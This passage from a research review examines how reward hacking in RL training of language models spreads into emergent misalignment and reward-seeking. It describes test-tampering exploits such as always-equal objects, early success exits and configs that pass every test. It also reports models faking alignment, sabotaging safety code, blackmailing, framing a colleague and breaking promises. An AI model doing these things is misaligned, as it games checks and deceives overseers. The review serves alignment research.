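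The analogy assumes that the reward is deterministic and always identifies a correct answer. The sail problem's reward is deterministic, but it rewards a wrong answer, 12.8, so a successful bandit learner would settle on that answer. Bandit theory also covers only the training problem, so it gives no reason to expect improvement on other problems or a difference between OLMo and Llama. When Hu and colleagues trained models on problems that the models initially solved less than 5% of the time, the models still mastered those problems, but test accuracy often fell below its starting level.

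*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) also starts with a single prompt. Its central quantity is the "gradient gap" $g^+ - g^-$, where $g^+$ is the average direction that makes correct answers more likely and $g^-$ is the same for incorrect ones. If $p$ is the success rate, then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)(g^+ - g^-)$$

Learning is slow when success is very rare or almost certain, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Like the bandit analysis, this describes how quickly a model learns its training task, but not what it learns about other tasks.

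### Measured reward and true accuracy

Even a tight generalization bound covers only the reward as the verifier measures it. Let $q$ be the share of the trained model's answers to new tasks that are false positives. True accuracy is at least $R(h) - q$, and false negatives can only make it higher. Combining this with the bound gives

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \hat{R}(h) - \text{penalty} - q$$

More tasks reduce the penalty but not $q$. And because $q$ depends on the trained model's answers, training can raise it.

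In an extreme example, the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, GRPO raised $q$ from about 30% to 97.2%. The measured reward generalized almost perfectly to new prompts. The failure was entirely in the verifier, and a generalization bound wouldn't have detected it.

Similarly, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for programming covers only passing unit tests. Estimating $q$ requires a more reliable check of the trained model's answers, ideally on fresh tasks. Fresh tasks also give much tighter statistical guarantees, because the model can't have adapted to them. A second theorem in the paper drops the $C(h)$ terms for fresh tasks. With 100 fresh tasks and many answers to each, the penalty is 0.14, compared with 0.64 for a 100-bit update and 100 training tasks.

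### Why good solutions and exploits grow together

When training includes a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, it is possible to work out the ideal end result exactly. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original probability of answer $y$ to some task, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the model being trained, $r(y)$ its average reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

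$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\left(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\right) + \beta \ln Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$F(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

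The last sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

With a pass/fail reward, every accepted answer gets the same multiplier, whether it is a good solution or an exploit. Suppose a model initially gives correct answers 20% of the time and uses an exploit 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts both:

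| Type of answer | Before training (%) | Optimum with β = 1 (%) | Optimum with β = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 38.0 | 80.0 |
| Exploit | 5 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| Rejected | 75 | 52.5 | 0.01 |

With the weaker penalty, accuracy and the share of false positives both quadruple, so the same formula describes elicitation and error amplification. An answer that the original model would never give still has zero probability after fine-tuning.

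The ratio of exploits to correct answers stays the same only if both earn the same average reward. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct answers at random but never rejects the exploit, the ratio at the optimum grows by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. This factor is about 2.7 for $\beta = 0.1$, but about $10^{43}$ for $\beta = 0.001$, the value Hu and colleagues used. A real run would stop long before reaching that optimum, but when the KL penalty is weak, even a small advantage in average reward can eventually determine which behaviour dominates.

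Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Moya and colleagues started with equal numbers of correct and copied answers, and both kinds earned the same reward. According to the formula, about half of the final answers should have been correct, but only 2.2% were. The formula assumes that the probability of each answer can change separately, whereas a neural network changes many probabilities at once and learns some behaviours more easily than others. For the same reason, the formula can't predict whether a good method or an exploit learned on one task will carry over to another.

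## Does exploiting a flawed reward spread to other behaviour?

Training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave on many others. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Their training was supervised, whereas a model that hacks its reward in reinforcement learning finds the bad behaviour on its own.

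Reward hacking can have the same effect, but less reliably. The strongest results come from Anthropic's private coding tasks, while effects in experiments on open models range from clear to almost none. One of the smallest RL experiments with a clear effect used 103 problems, so applying these findings to ten tasks takes some guesswork.

### Early results, mostly from supervised training

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) gave GPT-4.1 supervised training on about 1,000 examples of harmless cheating. In one example, the prompt says that a thank-you note will be scored by counting phrases like "grateful", and the answer is stuffed with them. Afterwards, the model also gave misaligned answers on unrelated topics, such as saying it wanted to rule as a dictator.

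In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested both supervised fine-tuning and RL. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. They then trained the reasoning model o3-mini by RL in four of the same subjects, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This also caused misalignment, so a model can become misaligned without being shown examples of bad behaviour.

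That grader rewarded bad answers on purpose. Ordinary reward hacking had milder effects. The team tested a version of o3-mini that had learned during RL to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, and a GPT-4o model trained with supervised learning on 6,000 examples of such cheating. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they were more likely than non-cheating versions to confidently answer questions that required tools they didn't have, and to remove safety checks when that helped with another goal.

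### Anthropic's coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found much broader effects. They took a pretrained Anthropic model and used RL to train it on coding environments chosen from Anthropic's production training because a model could exploit them. Outside researchers can't examine these environments, so it is hard to compare the number or variety of tasks with those in other studies.

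The team told the model about the exploits in both versions of the experiment. In one, they first trained it on synthetic documents, such as made-up articles, that described the exploits. In the other, they described the exploits in the prompt during RL. One exploit returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Another ends the program with a success code before any test runs. The third adds a configuration file that makes the testing software report every test as passed.

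Once the model learned to hack its reward, it also became misaligned in other settings. When the team asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Preventing the reward hacking, using more varied safety training, and using a method called inoculation prompting all worked better.

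### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, for example by saying that passing the tests is the only goal and that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it is following instructions and doesn't learn to treat itself as a rule breaker. The developer then leaves the permission out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model hacked more than 99% of the time in training.

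A simple calculation shows why permission could matter. When the KL penalty is weak, the ideal end result of pass/fail training is roughly the original model restricted to answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose the original model writes as a dishonest character in a share $s$ of its answers. This character uses the exploit with probability $u$, and the model's usual character uses it with probability $v$. If only exploits pass the tests, the dishonest character's share after training is

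$$s' = \frac{su}{su + (1-s)v}$$

With $s = 1\%$, $u = 90\%$ and $v = 1\%$, the dishonest character's share rises from 1% to 48%. If permission raises $v$ to 90%, the share stays at 1%, because using the exploit no longer distinguishes the two characters. Real networks don't contain two separate characters, but the calculation also suggests that an exploit is less likely to cause trouble if the usual character would often use it without permission. If that character would use it half the time, the dishonest share rises only to 1.8%.

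### An open replication

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained the models with RL on CodeContests, a public collection of thousands of competition programming problems, after removing the easy ones. They don't say how many problems were left. The environment allowed the same three exploits. The researchers told the models about these exploits either through about 70,000 synthetic documents or in a prompt that also told them not to use the exploits.

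The models usually learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed was weaker and less consistent. The table shows some of the most misaligned runs with the prompt, and every run in which a model learned to hack from documents alone:

| Source of exploit knowledge | Model | Overall score (%) | General questions (%) | Blackmail test (%) | Framing test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
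| Prompt | gpt-oss-20b | 4.1 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

In the blackmail test, the model learns that its company is about to introduce a system that can detect misalignment, and has information it could use as blackmail to stop this. In the framing test, it works as a trading assistant and can invent a rule violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI trading programme.

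The overall score is an average of six tests, but most of it often comes from one. In the first Olmo 7B run with documents, the framing test accounts for 84% of the score. The increase in that run's score may not be due to hacking, because a control model trained the same way with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned. The result for Olmo 32B is clearer, since its score rose significantly above its control's.

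The synthetic documents also complicate the comparison because they made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned before any RL, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. So some of the misalignment in these runs may come from training on documents about reward hacking rather than from the hacking itself.

Open models may also be less prone to emergent misalignment, at least on these tests. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, as in the original supervised experiment, its overall misalignment score rose by only about four points. They also used a stricter judge than MacDiarmid and colleagues, to avoid counting gibberish or confusion as misalignment.

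Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit in the replication. The team trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, some permitting hacking and some forbidding it. The model learned to hack with all of them, and the highest rates on the blackmail and framing tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But the experiment was a poor test of inoculation prompting because there was so little misalignment to prevent. Its runs included a KL penalty, and later runs suggested that misalignment is more likely without one.

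### Hacking on 103 problems

The RL experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* give stronger evidence for inoculation than the replication does, because they compare five runs per condition. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the 103 impossible programming problems described earlier, and a prompt that described the exploits, as in the prompted experiments above. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time, and they had become more misaligned on the blackmail and framing tests and in a wide range of simulated conversations. Models that never learned to hack did not become more misaligned. With an inoculation prompt, models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

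In the main experiment, the team tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training environments. Afterwards, the model spoke well of hacking and defended this view in debates. But once it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents or inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

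A model's stated opinion of hacking therefore does not reliably predict how learning to hack will affect it. The team thinks this is because pretraining links reward hacking with bad character, and the documents were too weak to break this link. Training on documents did create a new link, though. After training on documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists (people who judge actions by their results), a model that learned to hack also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack without these documents did not have this effect.

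### A few exploits in earlier training data

In these experiments, researchers told the models about the exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how a model could learn exploits by accident. The model plays a number game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target or make the test accept anything.

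The team first collected 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2% (fewer than 200) were exploits that o4-mini had used without being asked. The team then trained smaller models on the collected solutions with supervised learning, followed by RL on 4,000 new puzzles with the exploitable test as the reward.

Without the supervised stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during RL. After supervised training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started RL with a hacking rate near zero and ended above 96%, while their rate of real solutions fell. The supervised examples probably made the exploit just common enough to appear during RL and be reinforced. Llama-3.1-8B had the same supervised training but almost never hacked.

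The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overwrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through RL alone, always changed the target number.

The share of exploits in the supervised data mattered for three smaller models. With the dataset fixed at 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were exploits, and roughly 45 to 52% when 10 or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but took longer to get there when the data had fewer exploits.

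The hacking also spread to HumanEval's programming problems, where the models could see some of the tests but couldn't edit them, so cheating meant writing code that returned the expected outputs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after supervised training and 17% after RL.

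Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rewards, because they cheated differently on HumanEval than on the number puzzles. The change of method rules out simple copying. But the measure is the share of passing solutions that cheat, which would also rise if training on the puzzles had made the models worse at solving HumanEval problems honestly. Both tasks also involve code with tests, so the experiment shows hacking spreading to other programming tasks but does not show a general turn towards harmful behaviour.

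Of the remedies the team tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the exploits from the supervised data worked best. It kept hacking near zero and brought the rate of real solutions to about 78%. Penalising detected hacks during RL also worked without harming performance, and a larger penalty reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once the team removed the permission to hack from the prompt, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* makes a similar comparison on Qwen3-4B and reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without the loophole.

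### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

Developers usually train commercial models to have a consistent character before anyone fine-tunes them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether this training protects a model from a bad reward. They used synthetic documents, supervised examples and RL to train gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then ran two further kinds of RL that rewarded breaking the rules.

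The first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests when they were rewritten as mathematics problems. It used 1,034 requests, some of them harmless. On new requests of this kind, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps. The models with character training had reached about 60% by then and roughly caught up by step 120, so character training only slowed the change. A version trained without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the rule didn't cause the slowdown.

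The second kind of RL used coding environments that the model could exploit. It raised the original model's hacking rate on programming problems with impossible tests from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to hack too. But on the harmless tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same RL.

Neither kind of RL caused much emergent misalignment. The rate of extreme answers to general questions stayed near zero, although a test with 200 answers per model could easily miss a rate of 1%. When the models worked as agents, they took harmful actions more often after the first kind of RL and slightly more often after the second. One of the models with character training also lied more after learning to hack, but models trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks did too, so hacking may not be the cause.

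The models' reasoning suggests why the damage stayed limited. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with character training, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a makeshift knife is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. These models seem to have kept their rules and learned to make exceptions. The training also favoured narrow exceptions, because it penalised harmful answers to plainly worded requests.

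### A change of character or a local habit

There are two main explanations for how far misbehaviour spreads. According to the persona explanation, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including dishonest and cruel ones. Rewarding one bad behaviour strengthens the characters who would do it, which makes their other behaviour more likely too. The other explanation is that the model learns a habit tied to tasks like those in training.

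The best direct evidence for personas comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after supervised training on bad advice. One feature that grew stronger, which they called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some versions of o3-mini trained by RL to give wrong answers.

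The effects of inoculation and of the documents about consequentialism also fit the persona explanation. In both cases, the models generalised differently even though the exploits stayed the same and only their meaning changed. If the models had just learned a habit, such as exiting before the tests run, its effects shouldn't depend on what they had read about people who do that.

In other results, the behaviour seems to spread more narrowly. The OpenAI models that learned to cheat on code became more deceptive but did not give malicious answers to general questions, and the exploits from the number game spread to other code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the spread can be predicted before training. The distance between a new prompt and the average training example, measured in the original model's internal activity, strongly predicts how misaligned the answer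 will be. This is consistent with training mostly affecting behaviour on similar prompts.

The two explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes may depend on how the model hacks. In one pair of Olmo 7B runs, Golechha and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty often led the model to reason about an honest solution and then use the exploit anyway. They suspect that this kind of hacking is closer to memorisation and therefore spreads less. If they are right, something similar could happen when a model sees the same few tasks thousands of times.

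### From hundreds of tasks to ten

A small amount of hacking is enough to change a model. The runs with 103 problems went through them once, four per step. Nearly every model first trained on the synthetic documents was hacking within 10 to 15 steps, or 40 to 60 problems. Once hacking reached 100%, learning stopped and misalignment levelled off. Ten tasks repeated for a few hundred steps would give a model at least as much practice.

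Even one example can produce a broad change, at least with a method other than RL. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, researchers optimised a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to make the model write harmful code in response to a single prompt. The same vector also made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. But the researchers applied the vector to every prompt, whereas RL can change a model's behaviour on the training prompts and leave the rest mostly unchanged. In the one-problem mathematics runs, RL on one task also had broad effects, though useful ones.

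With only a few tasks, a model can more easily learn behaviour that works only on those tasks. Learning a general exploit is much easier than memorising the outputs of 103 separate tests, but with one task, memorising the output is just as easy. An exploit that works across tasks, such as exiting before the tests run, therefore seems more likely to spread from a small training set than a wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem.

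It probably also matters whether the model recognises what it is doing as cheating. A model that learns to answer 12.8 to the sail problem has no reason to see this as dishonest, and an honest model would sometimes give the same answer. In the earlier formula, $v$ is nearly as large as $u$, so the model's character should hardly change. Most errors in mathematical answer keys probably do not harm the model's character, though they can reduce its accuracy.

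The share of bad tasks may also matter. In supervised training on 6,000 examples, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% was insecure. One bad task in ten would fall below both thresholds, but if a run's only task is bad, there are no good tasks to dilute it. These thresholds may not carry over to RL, where a rare but reliable exploit can come to dominate a run.

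The greatest risk in a small run is therefore probably a judge that consistently rewards bad advice, or a coding environment that lets the model tamper with its own tests. A bad judge is a realistic concern for companies that fine-tune models on a few dozen legal or medical cases. A judge that scores confident answers above correct ones would resemble the grader that made o3-mini misaligned, and a model could learn from it without encountering an obvious exploit.

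## Does a narrow task set teach local tricks or a general habit of pleasing the grader?

A model can learn to cheat without learning anything about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the testing software to skip difficult tests. That habit works in Python projects but is useless for drafting a contract. A reward-seeking model instead works out what the grader will reward and does that, which could help on any graded task. It does honest work whenever it believes that honest work scores best, so reward-seeking doesn't have to involve cheating.

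Varied training arguably favours reward-seeking, because a trick that works on one task is reinforced only when the model trains on that task, while working out what the grader rewards is reinforced on every task. If so, training on very few tasks should mostly produce local tricks.

### One general strategy against several local ones

Suppose that on each task a model can make an honest attempt, use a trick that works only on that task, or use a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Before training, it uses the trick in 1% of its answers and the general strategy in 0.1%. Both always earn the reward, and honest attempts earn it less often.

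Let each strategy $k$ have a weight $w_k$, and let its probability $p_k$ be its share of the total weight. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the weight changes according to

$$\frac{d \ln w_k}{dt} = p_k (r_k - \bar{r})$$

where $r_k$ is the strategy's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Each task has its own weight $L$ for its trick, but all $n$ tasks share one weight $G$ for the general strategy, which therefore gets $n$ times as many chances to grow. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

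$$\frac{1}{L_0} - \frac{1}{L} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{G_0} - \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

where $L_0$ and $G_0$ are the starting weights. In a long run, the general strategy wins if $n$ is greater than $L_0/G_0$, which is 10 here, and the tricks win if $n$ is smaller. The table shows the position once only 1% of answers are still honest attempts:

| Tasks | Local tricks (% of answers) | General strategy (% of answers) |
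|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 98.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 98.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 98.9 |

The switch from local tricks to a general strategy is sudden because whichever strategy the model uses more also gets more practice. If the general strategy starts half as common, it needs twice as many tasks to become dominant. Dividing a fixed amount of training among more tasks slows learning but doesn't change the number of tasks at which the switch happens.

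The example assumes that the general strategy's gain from practice on one task carries over fully to all the others. If only a tenth of the gain carries over, the threshold rises from 10 tasks to 91. Ten near-copies of one task also wouldn't count as ten, because a trick that worked on one would work on all of them.

### A richer model of the same contest

The blog post *Physics of RL* (2026) develops this argument in a more detailed mathematical model. It sorts rollouts into those that reason about the reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own level of skill at the task. Both levels rise with practice, and either can eventually become high enough for a perfect score.

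In this model, reward-seeking can beat direct skill on a single task either by earning more from the start, if direct skill improves too slowly to catch up, or by starting level and improving faster. Adding similar tasks has the same effect as raising the learning rates, and the size of the increase depends on how well each skill and the habit of reasoning about reward carry over between tasks.

When reward-seeking starts with an advantage, more varied training can make up for a lower starting probability. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as in the simpler example. In further simulations, the tasks differed from one another and skills carried over better between similar tasks. More variety still favoured reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as direct skill.

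The argument depends heavily on those two conditions. One commenter on the post objects that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since knowing what a grader rewards doesn't help a model that can't produce it. In that case, it might be easier to improve the skill directly. Another point from the comments is that arithmetic also carries over widely but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour any strategy that works across tasks, including careful reasoning and checking one's work, so the argument doesn't show that it would favour a bad strategy in particular.

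According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would all do equally well in training, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### How much the starting point decides

Geodesic, an alignment research group, analysed a simpler case with only one task. When two strategies earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. If they start out equally common, chance can determine which one pulls ahead in a real run, because training uses a limited number of samples.

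In a second version, a hack always earns 1, while honest attempts earn an average of 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of problems. If the two start out equally common, the model learns to use the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to solve the problems and switches to the hack only if training continues long enough.

Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. Suppose a model sometimes solves a task to help the user and sometimes to score well, and both motives produce identical answers during training. Both then earn the same reward, so training strengthens the more common one. Two models could have the same training record and still behave differently once the grader is removed.

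### Traits that spread because they accompany reward

Other researchers have started to measure these pressures in language models. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a well-known formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, also describes how traits change during reinforcement learning. At its core, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. For a trait that appears in a share $q$ of answers, that covariance is

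$$q(1-q)(r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}})$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. It can "hitchhike" on something else that does. Like an exploit, though, it can't spread if no answer shows it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked the changes in models trained with GRPO.

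The formula also suggests that training on very few tasks may leave a model with more accidental habits than varied training would, though most would be harmless. On one task, a trait may accompany success by coincidence, as when a particular opening phrase appears in the better answers. Over many tasks, such coincidences should mostly cancel out, leaving the traits that accompany success on all of them.

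*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), an Apollo Research paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training methods. It aims to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

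### What later checkpoints of o3 did

The most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking comes from OpenAI's o3. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied copies of the model saved at different stages of one large run that trained capabilities without any safety training.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. Observing the model's usual behaviour wasn't enough either, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way when the grader rewards what the designers want.

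One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy wrote list comprehensions than the second. If the first copy wrote them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both copies read about both styles, so the gap can't come just from drawing attention to one of them.

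The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three such style choices, tended to grow during the run. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead put users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in conflict. The model had become more responsive to graders in particular, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

The team also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

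| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards honesty (%) | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 24 | 40 |
| Late | 9 | 87 |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The checkpoint mostly stopped breaking the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

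Reward-seeking increased with more reinforcement learning in these results, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of task variety. It has no matching run on a narrow set of tasks, and later checkpoints have had more training of every kind.

Training a model to hack its reward also increased the gap. On one coding-style choice, the average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The gap changed much less in a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned the hacking less thoroughly. Learning an exploit can therefore come with a general tendency to please the grader, but the size of the effect depends on the model and how it learned to hack.

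The o3 result may not apply to ordinary open models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and the effect did not replicate, so RLVR doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or not varied enough, or the model may be less able to reason about graders.

### When variety reduced hacking

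Varied training before reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do computing tasks by typing commands. They first gave it supervised training on either a narrow set of about 13,600 worked examples or a diverse set of about 78,000. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks with unreliable tests. In one version of the reward, half depended on the share of tests passed and the other half was given only if all the tests passed.

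When reinforcement learning followed the narrow examples, training rewards and scores on similar tasks rose, but performance on other benchmarks fell and the model's outputs became shorter. Yao and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the model was mainly passing some of the tests and then declaring the task finished. When the same reinforcement learning followed the diverse examples, performance on other benchmarks improved with either a partial-credit or a pass/fail reward.

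The team's explanation is that the better-prepared model had less need for shortcuts because it could solve the tasks. The reward formula shows why this ability could matter. An agent that reliably passes 80% of the tests and stops earns 0.4. If failed attempts at the whole task earned nothing, attempting it would earn more on average only for an agent that succeeds more than 40% of the time.

This comparison doesn't separate variety from size, because the diverse set was also almost six times as large. In a separate experiment on cleaner tasks, the team tested a diverse set of 13,600 examples. The model prepared on that set scored about the same as the narrowly prepared one before reinforcement learning and substantially better after it, so variety itself helped with honest learning. The team doesn't report the same test for hacking.

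### Why the two kinds of variety differ

In the toy models, varied supervised examples improve honest ability before any grader is involved, so the exploit has a smaller advantage when rewards begin. The model also gains nothing from guessing what a grader wants on these examples, because nobody is scoring its answers. Varied reinforcement learning tasks, by contrast, each create another chance for reward-seeking to be rewarded.

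*Select and Improve* (2026) offers some support for this division between the roles of earlier data and reward. In its experiments, reinforcement learning selected among strategies that the model had seen in pretraining, and the model could learn to use different strategies for different problems. The reward therefore determines which strategy the model chooses from the range that its earlier data provided. Varied earlier data can also do harm if it contains exploits. In the number-game experiment, fewer than 200 examples of cheating were enough to introduce the exploit.

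A model that can easily tell its tasks apart can learn a separate trick for each, which weakens the argument that training on varied tasks favours reward-seeking. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that training is more likely to produce mechanisms that are both simple and useful everywhere, but a collection of tricks may still be easier to learn when each trick is obvious.

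Narrow reinforcement learning can also teach general habits. Yao and colleagues divided about 3,500 filtered tasks into eight subject areas and tested training on fewer areas. Training on four worked as well as training on all eight. Training on only two, debugging and systems, worked less well, but overall performance was still well above its level before reinforcement learning, and it also improved in areas left out of the training, such as data processing. The team think that reinforcement learning mainly shapes how an agent organises its work. However, those two areas contained about 800 tasks.

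### What a tiny task set is likely to teach

No published experiment appears to measure reward-seeking after reinforcement learning on ten or fewer tasks, so any conclusion about such training is an inference. If the reward has a flaw that the model can find, the model is more likely to learn a local exploit than a general habit of pleasing the grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games without being told to, so a model doesn't need a wide range of tasks to find one. But with so few tasks, working out the grader's criteria gives a model little advantage over learning which responses scored well before.

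An exploit is local to whatever it depends on, which may be the grader instead of the task. Exploits that depend on the grader, such as impersonating a judge, seem to carry over readily to new problems. Using one still isn't reward-seeking if the model has learned only a phrase that works. Such a model would keep using the phrase even after learning that a new grader rewarded something else, whereas a reward-seeker would change its behaviour. Emergent misalignment is a separate issue, because there bad behaviour spreads through a change of character, which doesn't require any reasoning about graders.

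The main exception is a model that already seeks reward when the small run begins. In the numerical example, the general strategy needs more than ten tasks to overtake the local trick because it starts out ten times rarer. If it instead appeared in 5% of answers at the start and the trick in 1%, it would be ahead even with a single task.

Some models may already be in that position after large-scale reinforcement learning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, at the start of alignment training, responded to nearly any interaction by reasoning at length about what the environment was really about. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although a model can be aware of the grader without acting on that awareness.

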